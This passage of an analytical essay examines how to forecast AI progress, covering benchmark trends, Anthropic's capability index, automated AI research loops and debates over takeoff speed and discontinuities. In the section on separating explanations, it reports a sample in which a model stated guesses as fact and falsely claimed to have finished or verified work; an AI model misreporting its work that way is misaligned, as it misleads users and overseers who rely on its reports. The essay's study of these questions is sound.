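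The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

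Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. WeirdML can't be used to test this, because a program scores it too. If its steady trend is real, being easy to check is not enough for fast progress, which also depends on which tasks developers train their models on.

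### How the starting year changes the trend

A forecast based on METR's time horizon can depend heavily on where the trend begins. In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 13 hours in two years at the slowest of these rates and to nearly 300 hours at the fastest.

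If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, the starting year would have made little difference. The gap is therefore evidence that a single exponential doesn't fit the whole period. But a forecaster can't determine from the gap alone which rate to use. A fit that starts at a recent date reflects a change sooner, but it averages over fewer models and may capture an unusual period. When METR first suggested that growth had sped up in 2024, it had only six data points.

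*METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent drop in doubling time, from about 7 months to about 3.5, is probably temporary. If reinforcement learning produced the gains, they depended on how quickly developers scaled it up. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share up to a hundredfold, but after that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. The post predicts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027.

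Two years at the faster rate would still leave horizons about ten times as long as otherwise, because the models would have gone through nearly seven doublings instead of between three and four. Horizons would stay about two years ahead of the old schedule. A forecaster could treat this as a jump in *τ*. But the companies did not increase their compute any faster than before, so for a forecaster who had predicted horizons from compute, *F* changed, because the same compute now produced a longer horizon. Which explanation is right depends partly on what the forecaster was using to predict horizons.

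The same tests also produce an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50 per cent but on it, or slightly below, at 80 per cent. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the two horizons used to move together. Faster research should lengthen both. If only the 50 per cent horizon rises above its trend, the cause may be noise in the results from the few very long tasks, or models that attempt harder work without becoming more reliable.

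### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 2026 models are a good test case for the four explanations. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier models, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored about 1 point above it, which is within the margin of error.

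If all of Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, both models should have benefited. thezvi concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. Todd gives some support for this by noting that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If so, the forecasting model omitted size as an input. Claude Opus 4.8 also fits this explanation, since Anthropic reported in May that it scored about 3 points lower than Mythos Preview on the same benchmarks.

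Todd also considers other explanations. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might only be catching up with its competitors. AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case rapid progress should continue. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He finds the last explanation unconvincing because the models available during Mythos Preview's development were too weak. He thinks researchers had become about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

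Anthropic also interviewed the researchers responsible for the jump and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, but it could not publish the details. It added that Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in later models. Opus 4.7 came too soon to show that effect, so its ordinary score is no evidence that Mythos Preview was useless to researchers.

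Claude Mythos 5 provided a better test in June. Anthropic reasoned that if Mythos Preview had started a compounding trend, the next frontier model should be even further above the old line. It found that Mythos 5 was above the line by a similar amount, as though the line had shifted up once and then continued at its old slope. The table extends this test to later models, using the old slope of 13.6 points a year. The distances from the line are approximate because Anthropic recalculates all its scores when it adds a model.

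| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI score | Points above the old line | Points above it if the pace had doubled in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 3 | 11 |

The distance should have grown after April even at a constant doubled pace, so the scores are evidence against a lasting speed-up as well as against compounding. They look most like a one-off jump. But each score has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 points or more on either side, and the upper end of the interval for Mythos 5.1 is 169, only about a point below what a doubled pace would have produced.

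Opus 5 also complicates the explanation based on size. Anthropic reported that the model was the first in the Opus class to score above the trend, and called the picture "not conclusive". The company may have applied what it learned from the larger Mythos models to a smaller one. Its research may also have sped up overall, in which case the jump in April was an early sign of a change that reached the Opus models later.

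Looking only at released models also leaves out some of the company's best work, which METR's 1.9-fold estimate includes. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 did not suggest further acceleration, but also noted that its August risk report had described "early signs of potential acceleration". An outsider who had only the released models' scores could reasonably have concluded that the jump was over.

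### When the index and the ability separate

Even a precise index is useful to a forecaster only if it predicts what models can do. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting used AECI scores to predict time horizons for Mythos Preview before METR had published any. The predictions were 40.3 hours at 50 per cent success and 5.5 hours at 80 per cent. METR could not have confirmed the 40.3-hour prediction, because its longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. Its result for an early version of the model, at least 16 hours, is consistent with that prediction but also with much lower values. The 80 per cent prediction is a better test because METR has enough tasks of about 5.5 hours.

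Models with nearly the same index score can perform very differently on a long project. Anthropic gave an AI system 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. The final version of Opus 5 scores within a point of Mythos 5 on the index. Three runs are too few to rank the models.

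Anthropic also has an internal test, CoBench, that is closer to its own research. It gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and asks for the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 did better on it than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. The test covers real work, but every question has a known answer, so it is still weak evidence of how well a model can choose a research direction. Anthropic's June and July system cards both report that AI has sped up engineering more than research judgement. If that continues, a forecast based on the index will be too early for abilities that depend on judgement.

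### A faster car and a flying car

Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, describes two possible results of automated research. In one, AI progresses faster but remains the technology we know. Ball compares this to a car that passes a bystander at 200 miles an hour, followed by another at 300. The difference is enormous to the driver, but the bystander may not notice it. Ball therefore thinks the public could miss even a dramatic acceleration and conclude that automated research was a disappointment.

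In the other scenario, the car learns to fly. It works out how by itself, and the people on board can explain the design but did not create it. It also becomes as cheap as an ordinary family car. Here, both the nature of AI and the competition between AI companies have changed. Ball thinks nobody knows which scenario we will get, and that disagreements about how much to regulate AI often reflect different intuitions about which is more likely.

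The faster car closely matches a compressed calendar. It still follows the road, so a forecaster can prepare for it by moving her dates. The flying car requires a new *F*, because it can reach places that were not on her list or that she expected much later. This contrast describes the kind of progress, regardless of its cause. People could discover something that changes the nature of AI without much help from it, and fully automated research might produce only faster versions of familiar models.

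An index is better at detecting faster progress of the expected kind than at detecting a new kind of ability. It consists of existing benchmarks, so an ability that nobody has thought to test doesn't affect the score. When Anthropic measured Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks in its data were already too easy for the model, so a much more capable model might have scored only slightly higher. To notice new kinds of ability, forecasters need a list of events in the order they expect them, including some that should be impossible with current methods. If one of these events happened much earlier than expected, it would be a sign that the forecasting model is wrong, even if the index remained on its trend.

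### What would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence is how far successive models are from the old trend line. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. On Anthropic's index they were, but a single jump would also have put them there. The distance would keep growing only if the speed-up lasted. The comparison should include unreleased models, dated as METR dated them, so that a company can't change the apparent trend by delaying a release.

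A company could test whether a larger training run explains a jump by training a model with last year's compute and this year's methods. If that model scored as far above the old trend line as the larger one, size would not be the reason. A company could also compare models of the same class, as thezvi did with Opus 4.7, although the amount of compute used for each is not public.

Finding out whether a gain is confined to easily checked tasks requires measuring performance on tasks that no program can grade. Expert-graded research is the obvious choice, but it is slow. Reviewing ordinary use could take less work. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it claimed to have finished or verified work when it had not. Claude made these classifications. If Anthropic took the same kind of sample for every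 model and had people check the classifications, it could see whether reliability was improving as fast as the index.

None of these measures alone would show that AI had caused a speed-up. The case for feedback would be much stronger if the pace stayed high after hiring and chip purchases slowed.

Forecasters should also write down their predictions before a new model appears, including where they will place any break in the trend. The newest score strongly affects the end of the trend line, so almost any good model can look like a turning point while it is the latest. Anthropic tried to account for this by recalculating its index as of each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

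Even with good measurements, it takes months to tell faster progress from a wrong forecasting model. If each score is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, the difference between two independent scores is uncertain by almost 6. Scores rising at 15 and 30 points a year differ by that much only after four or five months. If one score rises at a constant 30 points a year and another starts at that pace but speeds up by half over the year, the gap takes about 11 months to get that large, and it is still less than 2 points after six months. By then, the company may have changed its training methods again, as developers did in 2024, and the forecaster would have to decide whether the newest models still belong on the same curve.

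## What forecasts assume about continuity, and which loop tests which assumption

A forecaster who extends a curve into the future assumes that AI progress will be continuous. "Continuous" can mean at least four things, and a forecast may depend on only some of them:

- No jumps: each new model is only somewhat better than the last.
- Steady rate: capability doesn't abruptly start to grow much faster or slower.
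- Unchanged returns: extra research effort brings as much progress, and meets the same delays and shortages, as when people did the research.
- Carry-over: when models get better at tasks that a program can check, they also get better at other tasks.

Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. If a company spends far more than usual on a single training run, one model's score might jump far above the trend before progress returns to its usual pace. If the company instead starts adding staff and chips twice as fast, progress might soon speed up without any one model standing out. In both cases, a given amount of research still achieves what it did before.

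Returns to research can change without altering the trend in progress. Suppose a laboratory's research effort and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple each year. AI then takes over the research, but copies of one model come up with fewer new ideas than the same number of people would, and the returns fall from 1 to 0.5. If effort now grows ninefold a year, efficiency still triples. The old trend continues, but a forecaster who expected efficiency to grow ninefold as well would be badly wrong. Carry-over can also fail without altering the trend, if a company's index keeps rising at its usual rate while research judgement, which used to improve along with it, stops improving.

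Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, also separates the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will emerge suddenly from the claim that explosive change will follow. People often treat these claims as one, but AGI could emerge gradually and then improve very fast, or emerge suddenly and improve slowly.

### The dispute over an abrupt rise

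The best-known argument about sudden progress began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. They debated the question again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky presented his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as a more coherent successor to the debate.

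Yudkowsky's main argument is that human history is a poor guide to what AI research will achieve. People used agriculture, science and computers to make further discoveries, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms. An AI system could use its gains to build larger, faster and better-designed minds, so he expects its growth to be far steeper than human growth. This is an argument against assuming that returns stay the same, and it doesn't require any single improvement to be large.

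Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that large gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder to find, because going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. In a post about the report, he adds that brains probably grew because better wiring had made extra brain tissue more valuable. Their growth therefore doesn't directly measure how much intelligence a bigger brain provides.

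The research group AI Impacts doubts that human evolution is evidence for an abrupt rise in AI capability. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. Humans may be far better than other apes at science without being far better at what evolution rewarded, and some of their success may come from sharing knowledge through language. AI developers do select for the abilities they want, so they would probably build many useful systems slightly below human level before reaching it.

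To show the danger of extending a smooth curve, Yudkowsky describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The result depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While *k* was below 1, the radiation rose after each pull and then levelled off, because each initial neutron led to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself. That total is 50 if *k* is 0.98 and 100 if it is 0.99. The same formula gives the final speed-up from a research loop below its threshold. Then the team pulled the rod out another 12 inches, *k* reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

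The change in *k* was tiny, but the radiation went from levelling off to growing exponentially. Someone who had only plotted the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. The growth was slow enough to control only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late. Without those delayed neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second at a *k* of 1.0006. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and AI need not behave like uranium. But the example shows that a growth rate can change abruptly when the quantity behind it changes smoothly. Fermi could predict the change because he had calculated *k*, whereas the published inputs for AI's loop strength are consistent with values above and below 1.

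Hanson also expects growth to speed up. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he predicts that intelligent machines will transform the economy more dramatically than farming or industry did. Yudkowsky cites an earlier estimate of Hanson's that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year, compared with roughly every two decades today. The two disagree mainly about where the growth happens. Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view as one in which AI systems contribute to the economy gradually, each accounting for at most a tiny part of progress. Yudkowsky thinks the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself could pull far ahead of everyone else.

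The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues for gradual change in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. He says that before anyone builds a very powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. AI Impacts similarly argues that copying doesn't create a jump by itself. Companies can run a new system on many machines at once, but it usually replaces software that was only slightly worse.

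Christiano also proposed a test, described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow takeoff" would require growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the usual rate. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano's test concerns the economy, which can lag behind AI. Suppose AI improves smoothly for five years while regulation keeps it out of most firms, and then the rules change and firms adopt it all at once. Output might double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. The test would count this as a fast takeoff even though no model was much better than the one before.

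### How often technologies have jumped

Historical data can show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

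Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 contained a jump of at least 10 years of progress, and 15 contained one of at least 100. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are higher than they would be for technology in general. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

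In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concludes that large jumps are more common than she had thought, but still not that common. On average, a trend had about a one in 1,000 chance per year of a clear century-sized jump. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

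AI Impacts' thresholds for a jump in progress are too high to be much use for AI today. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months, or 6 points, ahead of Anthropic's old trend. To count as even a moderate jump, it would have had to be ten years, or 136 points, ahead. Ten years of progress in a single year would still fall short, because it would put AI only nine years ahead of the trend. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI will never make a jump this large and still get nearly every date wrong.

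The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is measured against. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, and by that measure it was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

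A jump often comes with a new growth rate, but not always. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The land speed record, however, went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 around the time of the first jet cars, yet no record was ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend. Grace describes the link between jumps and rates as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump in one model's score is a reason to watch for faster growth afterwards.

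Smooth progress can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly the distance. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Anyone who had followed both the range and the speed of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

AI research may have a similar threshold. Suppose agents can carry out a project in one day, but a person needs nine days to plan it and judge the results. If a slightly better model can do the planning and judging in one day, projects take two days instead of ten. The no-jumps assumption would then fail for the pace of research, even though it still held for the models.

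### What each kind of research loop can test

Forecasters can look for jumps in the scores of successive models. To test the other assumptions, they need evidence from research itself, and different research loops suit different assumptions.

Loops in which a program can quickly check the results are the best place to test the assumptions of a steady rate and unchanged returns. A laboratory can take people out of such a loop completely, keep the number of chips fixed and see whether progress still speeds up. It also gets thousands of results within weeks, which is enough to see the shape of a curve. Research on new architectures might produce two large results a year, which is too few to show the shape because almost any curve fits two points.

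AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop would not strictly cause a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but if the steps sped up enough, the result might be hard to tell from one. It adds that such loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. Finding that AI contributes to AI research is therefore weak evidence of runaway growth, and a forecaster also needs to know whether the gains get larger or smaller.

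If the gains shrink, the agents may have reached their limit or the problem may have no room left. In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents nearly stopped making progress while people kept finding improvements, so the limit lay with the agents. If people had also got stuck, the plateau would have been little evidence about AI. The result is evidence against unchanged returns, but only for those models working alone.

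Another loop whose results are easy to check is in inference, the running of finished models. If AI makes models cheaper to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve both training and inference. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that this effect adds to the main research loop. If the main loop has a strength of 0.7 and the inference loop adds 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. But the extra 0.4 depends on how much additional AI researchers help improve training. If their contribution halves, the inference loop adds only 0.2, and the total drops to 0.9. If they contribute nothing, inference can keep getting cheaper at an accelerating pace without speeding up research on training. Cunningham and colleagues take the agents' plateau on NanoGPT as a sign that this loop is currently weak.

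Loops in which a program can grade every task can't test whether gains carry over to work that is hard to verify. Testing that requires research of the second kind, such as work on architectures or open-ended questions. If a new model scores higher on programming tests and also chooses better research directions, the gain has carried over. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had excellent engineering skills and poor judgement, which is a warning sign. But only a comparison of several generations of models can show whether judgement is improving more slowly than engineering.

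The same research can show whether old delays persist. Eth and Davidson discuss the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the compute-heavy experiments often needed to improve algorithms. They conclude that workarounds are possible. For example, a laboratory whose algorithms become four times as efficient could halve a four-month training run to two months and still produce a model as good as one trained with twice the compute by the old methods. If it uses the whole gain to make a better model, the run still takes four months.

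Forecasters would need to know how long companies take in practice to get an idea from its first small test into a frontier model. If this took nine months before agents arrived and still takes nine months when agents write nearly all the code, automation has not shortened the delay. If it drops to three months, forecasts based on historical data from human research will underestimate how fast progress will be.

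### Narrow and broad capability

Carry-over depends on how better algorithms affect both the narrow capability that feeds back into research and the broad capability that matters to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues work out when each kind of capability accelerates.

Let *k*<sub>1</sub> be the percentage by which narrow capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent, and *k*<sub>2</sub> the same for broad capability. Algorithmic progress accelerates if

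*φ* + *λ* × *m* × *k*<sub>1</sub> > 1

This is the earlier condition for a research loop, with narrow capability in place of general capability. The loop can therefore run away even if AI gets better only at improving algorithms.

Broad capability grows *k*<sub>2</sub> times as fast as algorithmic efficiency. Whether it accelerates therefore also depends on how *k*<sub>2</sub> changes. If *h* is the percentage by which *k*<sub>2</sub> changes when efficiency rises by one per cent, broad capability accelerates if

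*φ* + *λ* × *m* × *k*<sub>1</sub> + *h* > 1

Suppose the first condition gives 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating pace, but *h* is −0.3. The second condition then gives 0.9. The table shows each quantity relative to its starting value.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress | *k*<sub>2</sub> | Pace of broad progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
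| 1,024 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

By the last row, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, while broad capability is improving half as fast. If *k*<sub>1</sub> stays constant, an index of programming and mathematics would rise much faster than before, and people who use AI for other work would notice it improving more slowly.

A lack of data could lower *k*<sub>2</sub>. A laboratory can generate any number of programming problems with automatic tests, but it can't quickly find out how thousands of five-year business plans turned out. Better algorithms might then help less and less with business planning while still helping with programming.

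In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI first improves its general intelligence and only then becomes able to predict protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting these structures without general intelligence. This shows that a specialised system can master a hard scientific task long before AI has the broad abilities that people once thought the task required, though one case doesn't show that gains in one area never spread to others.

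In Cunningham and colleagues' earlier example, a narrow gain spreads because an AI system finds a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and perhaps to keep learning while people use them. Such a model might learn an unusual job from a few dozen cases, so the shortage of data would matter much less. *k*<sub>2</sub> would then rise, and *h* would be positive for a while. With *h* at 0.2, broad capability would accelerate even if the first condition gave only 0.9 and algorithmic progress was slowing down. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, and a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in broad capability would miss its effect.

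The paper acknowledges that this division is too simple. Work in programming and mathematics is easy to check but also valuable, so an acceleration limited to such fields would still affect the economy. The paper suggests it might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress in less self-contained fields remained slow.

### What published forecasts take for granted

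Progress can be continuous and still very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI that is far better than people follows within another year. The forecast doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, but it does assume that gains carry over to nearly every kind of work. If AI could only do jobs whose results are easy to check, it might never be able to do all jobs, however fast it improved at those.

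Davidson and Houlden's forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* begins after AI has taken over AI research. The table gives their probability for each outcome and the average pace that outcome implies, compared with recent years.

| Progress, in years at recent rates | Time it takes | Probability | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 1 year or less | About 60% | At least 3 times |
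| At least 3 | 4 months or less | About 40% | At least 9 times |
| At least 10 | 1 year or less | About 20% | At least 10 times |
| At least 10 | 4 months or less | About 10% | At least 30 times |

If three years of progress do happen within one year, the forecast implies about a two in three chance that they happen within four months. Davidson and Houlden count only gains from better software, so any growth in compute would add to that progress.

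The forecast clearly departs from the steady rate, but it relies on estimates of the returns to research done by people. Davidson and Houlden find that the result is sensitive to how quickly additional AI researchers become less useful and to how far software is from its limits. A simpler calculation with Jones's equation shows why. It assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes two months.

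| Returns to research, *r* | Effect of extra effort, *λ* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.82 times | No limit in the equation |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.91 times | About 8 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 times | Nearly 4 |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into about 11 months, so only the limits of software determine how far progress goes. If returns are half as high, efficiency rises less than 16-fold in the first year and progress keeps slowing. Both values of *r* are plausible for AI software. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

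Measuring progress in years also assumes that different abilities will keep improving together. In the recent past, a year of progress included better programming, writing and research judgement. If software research mainly improves programming, an explosion might bring ten years' worth of programming ability but one year's worth of judgement, which no single number of years would describe well.

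METR asked about the growth rate directly in a pilot survey published in August 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Growing three times as fast would fit three years of that growth into one, or about 1,700-fold a year.

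These answers are mainly about the steady rate. Someone could expect a threefold acceleration because companies will buy chips faster, without believing that returns to research will change or that gains will carry over. The respondents answered over a year before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If index scores keep rising with the logarithm of effective compute, as they have so far, a company that doubles its yearly gain in points has roughly doubled the growth rate of its effective compute. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic, a factor of 3, would then match the acceleration the survey asked about, though only at one company and on well-specified tasks.

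In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. This prediction is about automation, so it could come true even if progress slowed.

### Results that would count against each assumption

A forecaster can decide in advance which results would change her mind. For each assumption, the table gives one such result and another explanation for it that she would have to rule out.

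| Assumption | Result that would count against it | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No jumps | A model scores more than a year's progress above its company's trend, with unreleased models included | The company skipped the models that would have come in between |
| Steady rate | For two years, models gain as much every six months as they used to gain in a year | Developers trained more on the kinds of task in the index |
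| Unchanged returns | With people and chips held fixed, doubling the work done by agents brings much more or much less progress than doubling human work did on the same problem | The problem has little room left for improvement |
| Carry-over | Over three generations of models, programming scores rise quickly, but experts who don't know which model did the work see no improvement in open-ended research | The experts disagree too much to detect an improvement |

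If returns turned out to be higher than in human research but carry-over failed, a forecaster should bring forward her dates for AI that masters programming and mathematics, but not for AI that chooses good research questions. A single date for "advanced AI" can't reflect that difference.
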